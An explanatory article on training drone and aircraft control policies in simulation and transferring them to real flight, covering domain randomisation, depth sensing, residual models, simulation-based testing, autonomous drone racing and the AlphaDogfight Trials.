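Outside a motion-capture room, a drone has to find obstacles with its own sensors, usually cameras. Developers who train it in simulation must therefore simulate images as well as physics, but rendered images differ from real ones in texture, lighting and noise. Some researchers vary the rendered images so widely that realism hardly matters, while others try to make them look like photographs.

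### Training without a real image

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) asked whether a drone could learn to fly indoors without any real training images. They used 3D computer models of indoor spaces to render what a single colour camera on a drone would see.

Most indoor navigation systems of the time tried to reconstruct the geometry of their surroundings. Sadeghi and Levine instead used a neural network that predicts, from one image and one possible action, the probability that the action will end in a collision. The drone can then compare the candidate actions and choose the safest.

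Such a predictor has to learn from crashes. The researchers used Monte Carlo policy evaluation. They tried an action, let the policy fly the drone from there and recorded how the flight turned out. Repeating this many times gave an estimate of the collision probability.

The rendering, including textures and lighting, was heavily randomised so that the policy would work on real images. If every simulated wall were dark and every opening bright, the network could learn to steer towards bright pixels, and would then fly a real drone into a white wall. When colours and lighting change at random between training images, brightness no longer shows where the openings are, so the network has to rely on shapes.

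Sadeghi and Levine point out that the simulator was not particularly realistic, but the policy still flew a real quadrotor through indoor spaces. They had specialised the policy for following hallways and avoiding obstacles, so these flights are no evidence of how it would perform in forests or streets.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a general method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* and used it to locate objects for a robot arm. According to *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), the indoor flights inspired their work. The 2018 paper also reports a clear benefit from further training on real data, so a policy that works without real images may still work better with them. In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019), including Levine, combined simulated and real flight data because the simulated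 data were plentiful but of lower quality.

### Why depth transfers better than colour

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) kept most differences in appearance from reaching the policy by giving it depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. A brick wall and a white wall, both three metres away, look different in a colour image but the same in a depth image. The simulator still has to get the shapes of obstacles right, but paint, bark and the position of the sun matter much less.

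Depth images have errors of their own. A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side, and software finds the same point in both. The point's shift between the pictures, called the disparity, gives its distance:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},\qquad |\Delta Z|\approx\frac{Z^{2}}{fB}\,|\Delta d|$$

$Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing between the two lenses and $d$ the disparity in pixels. The second formula gives the distance error $\Delta Z$ that results from a small disparity error $\Delta d$. For a given disparity error, $\Delta Z$ grows with the square of the distance. If a camera has a focal length of 350 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a half-pixel disparity error changes the measured distance to a tree 5 metres away by about 0.3 metres. At 20 metres, the same disparity error changes the measurement by almost 5 metres.

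The software may find no distinctive point to match on fresh snow or a bare wall. Loquercio and colleagues flew their drone over snow-covered ground, through thick vegetation, and from dim interiors into daylight, a change in light that is difficult for any camera. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), a later overview by the same group, attributes the transfer to using depth images with realistic simulated sensor noise. Training on clean simulated depth would not have prepared the policy for the errors of a real stereo camera.

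### A teacher that knows the whole scene

Learning to interpret images and to fly at the same time takes a lot of trial and error. Loquercio and colleagues instead used privileged learning, in which a student learns from a teacher that has information no real drone would have. Their teacher has a complete 3D map of the simulated scene, the drone's exact state and unlimited computing time to search for good trajectories, whereas the teachers in *RAPTOR* each specialised in one simulated aircraft.

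The student receives only a noisy depth image and inertial measurements. Copying the teacher is harder than it sounds, because there is often more than one right answer. Suppose a tree stands straight ahead, and the teacher passes it one metre to the left in half the examples and one metre to the right in the rest. If the student gives a single sideways distance $x$ and training minimises the average squared error, that error is

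$$\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)^2=x^2+1$$

The minimum is at $x=0$, where the drone hits the tree. Loquercio and colleagues' student policy can avoid this compromise because it outputs several short trajectories with an estimated score for each. The drone starts to follow one of them and soon replans from a new image.

A conventional system builds a map, plans a path and then follows it. The policy goes straight from image to trajectory, which saves time. The drone flew at 10 metres per second, so it covered a metre in every tenth of a second spent on processing. Without further training, the policy flew through dense forest, past derailed trains and among collapsed buildings, none of which it had been trained on. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* reports that the policy did better than conventional obstacle-avoidance systems.

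However, the student cannot copy every decision the teacher makes. The teacher may turn left because it has information that the gap on the right is a dead end, but the two gaps look identical in the student's depth image.

### Success rates at different speeds

The policy in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* also had trouble with dead ends. In the first stage of training, it received extra reward for staying near the path of a planner with access to the whole scene. In the second, it trained among denser pillars, panels and walls. The researchers dropped the extra reward in this stage because a cluttered scene has many equally good routes, and rewarding only one would mislead the policy.

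They tested it on random simulated obstacle courses, with 1,000 runs planned at each speed limit.

| Maximum speed | Successes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 992 | 8 |
| 2 m/s | 985 | 13 |
| 3 m/s | 989 | 10 |
| 4 m/s | 967 | 28 |
| 5 m/s | 943 | 44 |
| 6 m/s | 878 | 110 |
| 7 m/s | 780 | 265 |

The outcomes at 7 metres per second, including timeouts and runs that left the course, add up to 1,100, so at least one count must be wrong. If the error is in the success count, the correct figure is 680. Either way, the policy fails far more often above 5 metres per second. The researchers attribute this to its short memory, which prevents it from backing out of a dead end and trying another route.

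All 24 outdoor flights had a speed limit of 3 metres per second, at which the simulated drone had succeeded 98.9% of the time. The drone flew between pillars in a field and a courtyard, in crosswinds of up to about 4 metres per second, and did not hit anything. Twenty-four flights without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 12% per flight. They are also little evidence of how the drone would perform at 6 or 7 metres per second, where the policy began to fail often in simulation.

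The paper counts all 24 flights as successes because the drone stopped within a metre of its goal according to its own position estimate. In 18 of them, that estimate came from a camera and inertial sensors and drifted by up to 3 metres. Measured by tape, the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal in these flights. The team flew each of nine combinations of course and starting point twice, and the average measured distance was above a metre for every pair, so at least nine of the 18 flights ended outside the paper's one-metre limit. In the six flights with satellite positioning, the average distance was 0.81 metres. The avoidance policy worked in both sets of flights, but a delivery drone with the same drift could leave a parcel in the wrong garden.

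The real drone was also much heavier than the simulated one used in training, at over 7 kg compared with 0.75 kg. The policy output only velocities and a turn rate, which the real drone's own controller converted into motor speeds. The training also penalised jerky commands, which a heavy drone cannot follow closely.

### Matching simulated and real depth

The same team blurred its simulated depth images by averaging neighbouring pixels. Where a trunk 3 metres away stands in front of a hedge 15 metres away, blurring gives the pixels along the trunk's edge distances between the two, where there is no object. Random noise added equally to all pixels would not concentrate errors at edges. The researchers chose blur based on their experience outdoors and published no measured comparison with other kinds of noise.

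The policy also benefited from real images. Before the flight training, the team used real depth images from streets, trails and buildings to teach a network to compress each depth image into 128 numbers. The flight training then took place entirely in simulation.

*Learning Visual Navigation for Drones in Cluttered Environments* (Yu, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, takes the opposite approach, making real images resemble simulated ones. Yu first trained an encoder, a network that compresses images, on perfect simulated depth. He then adjusted it so that noisy images from a real stereo camera produced similar compressed descriptions. Adjusting only the encoder needs less data than retraining the flight policy, and it is safer because the drone's learned responses do not change. With the adapted encoder, a drone avoided obstacles in dense forest.

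The thesis also covers MAVRL, a policy that flies a drone fast in open spaces and slows it down among obstacles. Its network is trained to reconstruct past depth images as well as the current one, so it retains information about obstacles that have left the camera's view. In AvoidBench, Yu's own set of simulated test courses, MAVRL balanced speed and safety better than the alternatives.

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* compared its policy with MAVRL in a different simulator. MAVRL did as well or better when the drone resembled the one it was trained on, especially among dense obstacles, but its success rate fell quickly as the drone became heavier. The newer policy did better in 26 of 35 combinations of drone size and obstacle density. Each team's tests favoured its own policy, so a buyer would need to know which conditions the drone will operate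 in.

### A photorealistic copy of one room

In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints*, Miao, Shen and Mitra (2025) built a realistic simulator, FalconGym. They wanted a drone with an ordinary colour camera to fly through gates with a 38 cm radius in a 6 by 6 metre indoor area. For each of three tracks, a person walked around with the camera for about five minutes and took about 1,500 pictures, while motion capture recorded where each was taken. A neural radiance field, a network that learns how a scene looks from every direction, then took about 15 minutes to train. FalconGym can therefore render the track from positions where no picture was taken.

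A second network learned to estimate the drone's position from 10,000 of these rendered images. The researchers measured this network's errors and added similar ones while training the flight controller, so that the controller would still choose the right action when the position estimate was slightly wrong.

In FalconGym, the controller passed every gate in ten laps of each track. The real drone, flying at about 1 metre per second, passed 115 of 120 gates, or 95.8%. All five failures occurred at the second gate of the U-shaped track, where the drone failed on five of its ten laps.

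The team found small rendering defects in the simulated scene there. When they replaced a real image with the defective rendered image from the same position and kept the other inputs the same, the controller's commands changed markedly. This is unusually direct evidence that a specific visual error caused a failure. The average position error had not revealed the problem, because it was nearly the same in simulation (26 cm) and in reality (27 cm).

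The remaining gates show a different gap. Miao and colleagues also flew a controller that received the drone's exact position and did not use the camera.

| Track | Exact position, simulated | Exact position, real | Camera, simulated | Camera, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.5 cm | 6.2 cm | 6.3 cm | 10.7 cm |
| U-turn | 3.4 cm | 9.8 cm | 10.1 cm | 11.1 cm |
| Figure-8 | 5.1 cm | 9.3 cm | 5.1 cm | 9.4 cm |

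The figures are mean distances from the centre of the gate. Between simulation and reality, the error grew by an average of almost 5 cm for the controller that used no images and about 3 cm for the camera-based one. Most of this loss of precision therefore probably comes from FalconGym's simplified physics, in which the drone accelerates exactly as commanded, and would remain even with better images.

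The drone also relied on a ground workstation to run the networks. Its controller had the position of each gate in advance and used motion capture to identify the next one. Each simulated scene reproduces one track in one room, so flying in a new place requires new photographs. Loquercio and colleagues, by contrast, could fly their drone in a forest that nobody had scanned.

### Real camera images with virtual obstacles

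Developers also use simulators to test finished systems. In *World-in-the-Loop Simulation for Autonomous Systems Validation*, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2021) compared two simulators with flights of a commercial quadrotor and found scenarios that the drone passed in simulation but failed in reality. They proposed an intermediate test in which the real drone flies while its software receives a mix of real and simulated sensor data.

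The real drone flies in a room while a simulated copy flies through a virtual scene. For each sensor, the test software can convert the real and simulated data to a common format, filter out unwanted parts and merge the rest. To add an orange gate, for example, it keeps only the orange pixels of the simulated image and lays them over the real one. The drone's software then has to respond to a gate that is not in the room. In an example from the LESS Lab, the research group that developed the method, the drone flies into the virtual gate without damage.

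Tan and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor around virtual obstacles, but gave the policy the obstacles' exact positions. Here the software must recognise the obstacle in an image with real noise, blur and background clutter, and real motors must carry out its commands. The simulators had left out or simplified these conditions. The mixed tests exposed failures that pure simulation had missed, at much lower risk than field tests.

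The method has its own limitations. It produced 17 mixed images a second, while the drone's camera records 60. That was enough for this drone, whose perception software ran 5 to 15 times a second, but it might be too few for a faster one. The system also needs the drone's exact position, which motion capture provided here, to draw the gate in the right place. Unlike a real gate, a virtual one does not disturb the air or cast a shadow.

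*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) extends such comparisons to a small self-driving car. It compares pure simulation, two intermediate methods and real driving, and assesses actuation, perception and driving behavior separately. A similar comparison for drones would help developers choose the cheapest test that can reveal a given kind of fault.

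### Searching for dangerous variations of a flight

A simulated test is only useful if it contains the situations that cause trouble. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presents a method that reproduces a real flight in simulation from its log, then searches for similar but more dangerous flights.

For the first step, they flew a quadrotor with the PX4 autopilot around a cargo container in an empty car park. Sending the same commands to a simulated drone would not reproduce the flight, because its motors, weight and wind are different. They instead put a box in the simulator and changed its position, size and angle until the simulated path matched the real one. To compare two paths flown at different speeds, they used dynamic time warping, which pairs up points so that the total distance between them is as small as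 possible:

$$C(i,j)=\lVert s_i-t_j\rVert+\min\{C(i-1,j),\;C(i,j-1),\;C(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Here $s_i$ is point $i$ on the simulated path, $t_j$ is point $j$ on the real path, and $C(i,j)$ is the lowest total mismatch from pairing the paths up to those points. The minimum allows the comparison to advance along either path or both.

From one starting arrangement, the search reduced the mismatch score from 384 to 63. Repeated runs of the same simulated flight had an average mismatch score of 58.5, so the match was nearly as good as the simulator's randomness allowed. The largest gap between the paths shrank from 6.9 to 1.1 metres.

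Ten repeated searches produced different boxes but nearly the same path. Khatiri and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because the drone flies the same way in each case. But a matching path does not prove that the simulated scene is right, because two boxes that lead to the same path may lead to different ones once the tester adds a second obstacle.

The second experiment started from a separate, purely simulated mission and not from the container flight. The drone flew safely around a building-sized box, with a second box well out of the way. The search then moved the second box to reduce

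$$F=\min_{p}\sum_{o}d(p,o)+2\min_{p,o}d(p,o)$$

where $d(p,o)$ is the distance between a point $p$ on the flight path and an obstacle $o$. The first term draws the obstacles together around the path, and the second rewards a close pass to any one of them.

All ten searches found an arrangement in which the drone sometimes crashed. On average, it hit an obstacle in 25% of simulations of these arrangements and came within 1.5 metres of one in 84%. With the boxes even closer together, the drone consistently went around the left side without trouble. It was in danger only at intermediate spacings, where its route varied from run to run, so a tester who tried one wide gap and one narrow gap would have passed it.

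Nobody flew a real drone through these arrangements, so the crashes show a weakness of the autopilot only in simulation and suggest where to look for weaknesses in the field.

### What a simulated pass is evidence for

How much a pass is worth depends on whether the simulator could have produced the failure. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular fault, if the drone has it, makes one simulated run fail. If the runs are independent and a drone without the fault always passes, then after $n$ passes

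$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid n\text{ passes})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid n\text{ passes})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times(1-q)^n$$

The left side is the odds that the drone has the fault after the tests, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before them. If a fault causes a crash in a quarter of runs, one pass lowers the odds by only a quarter, but ten passes lower them to about an eighteenth of their original value. So repeating a scenario is worthwhile even when nothing in it changes.

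If the simulator cannot produce the fault, $q$ is zero and the odds stay the same however many simulated tests the drone passes. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a bug that, for several months, spoiled about one in seven of the researchers' real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. Ten real take-offs would have had a 79% chance of revealing it, and twenty a 95% chance.

Simulated tests did not reveal the faulty gate in FalconGym because the researchers trained and tested the controller in the same reconstruction. The test images contained the same defects as the training images, and every simulated lap succeeded. Testing in a second simulator, as Yu did with a policy trained elsewhere, can expose some of these faults, but not those caused by something both simulators leave out.

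Drones can also fail in simulation in ways that they don't in the field. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested drones by fuzzing, or feeding them many unusual or badly timed inputs to see what breaks. Of six faults found in simulation, four also occurred in the field. The other two came from differences in how the simulator handled emergency procedures and geofences, the virtual boundaries of a flight area. With only six cases, the share of simulated faults that also occur in the field could plausibly be between 22% and 96%. Each simulated fault is still worth testing in the field, particularly since some of the faults had gone unnoticed through months of ordinary development and testing.

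### From test generator to release check

Khatiri has since developed the flight-replay method further. His doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), describes an international competition in which researchers' programs place obstacles to make a simulated PX4 drone fail. Eleven programs entered in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 rules limited each test to three obstacles and rewarded variety, because developers learn little more from many versions of the same crash than from one.

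The robot maker ANYbotics adapted the method for its four-legged inspection robot. On one set of generated tests, an experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of its missions and an improved one completed 71.2%. The tests are deliberately difficult, so these percentages help compare versions but do not predict how often a robot will fail at a customer's plant. After a six-month trial, the company made such tests a required check before each software release. It later moved some of them to a faster simulator, which cut their running time from over four hours to under ten minutes.

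The thesis also describes a monitor for faults that testing has missed. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the control signals of normal drone flights. When it reconstructs the current signals badly, the drone is probably behaving unusually, for example hesitating between two routes. At best, 96% of its alarms about such indecision were correct, and some came up to 50 seconds before the drone entered an unsafe state. This work used large sets of simulated flights, so the monitor has a reality gap too. Gusts or sensor noise that were missing from its training could set off false alarms.

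## Racing drones that beat human champions

In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from an onboard camera and steer small quadrotors through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) presented Swift, an autonomous drone that won most of its races against three human champions. They trained its control policy in simulation. Racing is the strongest success so far for this kind of training because it takes a drone to its physical limits, where simulators are least accurate.

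### How Swift flies

Swift's camera unit estimates the drone's position and speed 100 times a second by tracking visual features from image to image and combining them with motion-sensor data. In fast flight the images blur and the estimate drifts. A neural network also finds the corners of the gates, and Swift compares them with its map of the track to calculate where the drone is. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses this position to correct the drift.

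The control policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers describing the drone's estimated state, the position of the next gate's corners and the previous command. It outputs total thrust and turn rates, the same commands that human pilots give, and ordinary racing firmware converts them into motor speeds.

Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones completing 100 million steps between them. It rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and penalised abrupt commands and crashes. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to match one type of drone on one track instead of randomising the drone's physical properties. Their copy of the firmware predicted individual motor commands to within 1%.

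### Residual models from 50 seconds of flight

The researchers corrected the remaining differences, in both perception and physics, with residual models fitted to real flight data.

To collect the data, they flew the first policy on the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture gave the policy its position and recorded the drone's true path, while the onboard sensors produced their own estimates. Comparing the two gave the perception error. Comparing real with simulated acceleration gave the error in the physics, mostly aerodynamics. The corrected simulator can be written as

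$$a_{\text{sim}}(s,c)=a_{\text{model}}(s,c)+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\in N(s,c)}r_i,\qquad \hat{s}=s+\varepsilon(s)$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the commanded thrust and $a_{\text{model}}$ is the acceleration the original simulator predicts. $N(s,c)$ is the set of five recorded moments most similar to the present one, and $r_i$ is the acceleration error at moment $i$. The policy receives the estimate $\hat{s}$, which differs from the true state by a random error $\varepsilon(s)$. This error is drawn from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that generates many smooth error curves consistent with the recordings. The team modelled perception errors as random because they varied between flights, whereas the physics errors largely repeated.

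The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of recording and training changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

The method needs little data, but the correction works only in states similar to those in the recorded flights. If the drone enters a state unlike any in the recordings, even the five most similar moments may differ too much to give a useful correction. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. A new track would therefore require new recordings, and a motion-capture system to make them.

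### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the human pilots had a week to practise on it. Their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift. The first to complete three laps won.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best by a human pilot. Swift won 60% of the 25 races overall, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79%, so the human pilots could have won a longer series.

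Only two of Swift's ten losses came from flying more slowly than the human. Four came after it collided with the opponent's drone and four after it hit a gate. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew as fast as it could even when it had a clear lead. A human pilot in that position might slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots could also continue after a crash if their drone still flew, but Swift was not trained to do so.

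Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift, only in simulation, with three methods that lacked the residual models: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained there with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three finished the course under ideal conditions. When the simulation included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, none of them could complete a lap, while Swift finished with slightly slower laps.

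This comparison favours Swift, which had trained on the same model of perception errors that the test used. The researchers acknowledge this, and in one further test they gave the rivals that model too. The rivals got further with it, but only Swift finished reliably. The result is good evidence for residual models but weaker evidence against domain randomisation, which the winners of the next major race relied on.

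### One camera in Abu Dhabi

Although Swift raced using only onboard sensors, its preparation depended on motion capture. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League banned external tracking at every stage of its first drone championship, in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones and built a course of 11 gates in a 100-by-30-metre hall. Each run was two laps, and the rules barred teams from measuring the track precisely.

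A team from Delft University of Technology won both the main time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The 966-gram drone carried one forward-facing camera, an accelerometer and gyroscopes, and a small computer with a graphics processor. One neural network marked the pixels belonging to gates, and software used the gates' corners and a map of the course to calculate the drone's position. A second network, with three layers of 64 units, turned the drone's estimated state directly into motor commands 500 times a second. It replaced the usual low-level controller, whose responses are hard to predict when the motors approach their limits.

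The control network learned entirely in a simplified simulator and flew the real drone without further training. For most of the Delft policies, the simulator varied nearly all physical properties by 40 to 50% during training. The fastest policy was trained with narrower ranges for some properties, down to 15%, and with different rewards. The gate network learned from seven artificial images for every real one. The artificial images were made by pasting gates onto pictures of warehouses, car parks and empty halls.

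| Heat | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | No time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | No time |
| Final | No time | No time |

The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster whenever it finished. However, neither the drone nor its opponent recorded a time in the final.

This win was in the news again in October 2026, for example in DeGeurin's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026). By then a human had won the league's next championship duel. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that TII Racing recorded the fastest autonomous lap at the January 2026 event. But its drone lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim. Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Kim waited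 for the drone to make a mistake and took his chance when it did.

### Crashes the simulator did not predict

Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their policies 100 times in simulation. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate. All the policies succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated flights. On the real track, the most reliable policy, which took about 23 seconds, completed 38 of 43 flights. The 17-second policy that won the time trial completed 5 of 7 flights.

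Both of that policy's crashes began with the accelerometer. Hard turns, vibration and sensor noise pushed it to its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, beyond which its readings were wrong. These errors quickly made the drone's position estimate inaccurate. The team changed the software so that when a reading differed greatly from the prediction of a model of the drone's motion, it used the prediction instead.

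The policy completed two of four flights before this change and three of three afterwards. Three successes don't rule out a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Better evidence comes from running the new software on recordings of the failed flights, where it correctly tracked the drone into the gate that the drone had hit.

Another fault came from the camera cable, which bent under high thrust and touched other electronics. The resulting interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. The software tolerated much of the corruption because it discarded gate corners that did not fit its predictions. In one flight the drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted.

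The camera also sat on a flexible mount, so its angle changed after impacts and repairs. Without motion capture, the team used the gates as a reference. They flew the course with one of the safer policies, then had software calculate where each gate should have appeared in the images and compare that area, $A$, with the area $B$ that the gate network had marked:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

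The score is the area that $A$ and $B$ share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The method then searches for the camera angles that give the highest average score. In a test on race data that started with each angle 2 degrees off, 40 search steps raised the average from 0.64 to 0.78 and brought the angles to within about 1 degree of a separate calibration. The method depends on knowing the size, shape and position of the gates.

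### Failing at the second gap

A gate 1.5 metres wide leaves a racing drone plenty of room. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, a drone 38 cm wide and 10 cm high had to tilt to match the angle of openings measuring 60 by 20 cm, with 5 cm to spare on each of the long sides. It passed through 29 of 30 single gaps that were tilted sideways by up to 60 degrees, and it also flew courses of two or three physical gaps placed close together.

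On one three-gap course, however, a policy that finished in simulation sometimes hit the second or third gap when it flew the real drone. The gaps were virtual. Motion capture tracked the drone, and a computer generated the image of the gap that its camera would have seen, so poor camera images cannot explain the failures. Accumulated drift off course probably doesn't explain them either, because the recorded states after the first gap did not differ significantly between simulation and reality.

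One of the researchers' two hypotheses concerns the policy's internal memory. The policy gets no measurement of its position or speed and must infer both from a sequence of images, tilt readings and its own commands. In simplified form,

$$h_t=g(h_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t,o_t,a_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $o_t$ the current observation, $a_t$ the command and $g$ the learned rule that updates the memory. Two drones can be in the same place, moving at the same speed and receiving the same image, and still respond differently because their earlier observations differed slightly. A recording of position and speed would not show the cause.

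During training, the team had tried to prevent a related problem, in which a policy learns to predict the drone's motion from its own past commands. Such predictions work only as long as the real drone responds like the simulated one. The team applied random forces to the simulated drone so that the policy would rely more on its camera. Without these forces in training, the camera-based policy succeeded markedly less often on the real drone at steep gap angles.

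The other hypothesis is that consecutive gaps leave the drone too little room to recover from an error. On the way to a single gap, the drone can correct a small error over several metres. After it passes one gap, its position and tilt limit how it can approach the next. On another course, the gaps are 0.8 metres apart and their tilts differ by about 75 degrees. At the policy's maximum roll rate of 6 radians per second, rolling through that angle takes 0.22 seconds, during which a drone flying at 4 metres per second would travel 0.87 metres. Because this is more than the distance between the gaps, the drone has to slow down to complete the roll in time, and it has almost no time to correct a mistake.

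In a simulated experiment, a drone flew towards a moving gap that suddenly stopped, and the outcome depended on how far away the drone was at that moment. At 2 metres, it adjusted and passed through. At 1 metre, it was too close to adjust and too far out of line, and it crashed. At 0.5 metres, it was already aligned well enough to pass through.

The paper does not test the two hypotheses against each other, and both may be right. Flying the same course with the policy's teacher, which receives exact measurements and has no memory, could separate them. If the teacher passed all three gaps, memory would become the most likely cause. In tests on the real drone with single virtual gaps, the teacher did much better than the camera-based policy at steep angles when the opening shrank to 51 by 17 cm. At 42 by 14 cm, both usually failed. These results suggest that as gaps shrink, sensing and memory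 limit the drone first, and that lack of room limits it at smaller sizes, whatever information it has.

The training method may also contribute. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* argues that a student trained to copy a teacher's commands cannot adapt when the drone's dynamics change, because those commands were best only for the drone used in training.

### What a race holds fixed

Racing drones have a map of the course, and the gates are easy to recognise. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the Abu Dhabi course as a series of identical square gates in an area of 95 by 28 metres. The races took place indoors, without rain or gusts, and nobody jammed the drones or disguised the gates. Swift depended on consistent conditions like these, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make its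 perception fail.

In a race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft, and finished third.

The scoring also differs from what most users need. The Abu Dhabi time trial gave each team 15 minutes and counted only its fastest run. If a drone completes five flights in seven on average, and the flights are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of finishing at least one of five attempts but only a 19% chance of finishing all five. A delivery company would care about the second figure.

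The AI Grand Prix, a competition founded by the defence company Anduril, did not tell teams exactly where the gates would be, which racing teams usually know. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that 15 teams reached the semi-final in California after two rounds of virtual qualifying. One team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone find a gate, fly through it carefully and only then look for the next, which its chief executive compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The team came ninth and qualified for the final. Two teams' experiences prove little in general, but they show how much the task changes when teams don't have an exact map, even though the drones still have gates to look for.

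In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) call the 2025 win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war, referring to the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The comparison also points to a limit, since every game of Go uses the same board and rules.

The same training methods already work outdoors, as Loquercio and colleagues showed in a forest and *RAPTOR* showed in wind. But the forest drone flew at 10 metres per second with a depth camera, while the Delft drone reached 28 metres per second in a hall with mapped gates. Developers can reuse the training methods in a forest, but not the racing policies, because those rely on gates to steer the drone and correct its position.

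## AI pilots from simulated dogfights to a real jet

Testing a machine-learning pilot is riskier in a fighter jet than in a racing drone because a crash can kill the crew. Even so, DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved such pilots from a simulator to a full-size jet in less than two and a half years. In August 2020, it held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put similar software in control of a modified F-16.

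### Five wins in a simulator

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator. Eight teams each entered an agent, a program that flew a simulated F-16 against one opponent. The laboratory supplied practice opponents, ranging from an aircraft that flew straight and level to an agent that had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

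The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. It won all five fights, mostly with quick gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and survived the early passes only in the last fight.

An agent that wins five out of five fights could still have a true win rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

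### What the agents had that pilots lack

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, without sensor noise. A pilot in a real fight has to judge an opponent's movements by eye or from instruments. The organisers showed Banger similar information in a virtual-reality headset, but Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that they could only partly reproduce the agents' perfect knowledge for a human.

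This knowledge was especially valuable because of how the simulator scored gunfire. It did not simulate bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, reaching 1 degree to each side, at a distance $d$ between 500 and 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage per second was

$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

The last column of the table, calculated from the shape of the cone, shows how far sideways an agent could misjudge its opponent's position and still hit if its aim was otherwise perfect.

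| Distance | Damage per second | Largest sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 9 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 17 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 35 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 0 | 52 ft |

Close attacks did the most damage but left the least room for error. The Heron agent had exact positions, so the small margin did not put it at a disadvantage. An Air Force weapons school graduate called its aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). The same tactic could fail with position estimates from a noisy sensor.

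The simulator also lacked the safety rules of real training flights. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, but the scoring did not penalise near-collisions. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the winning agent had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

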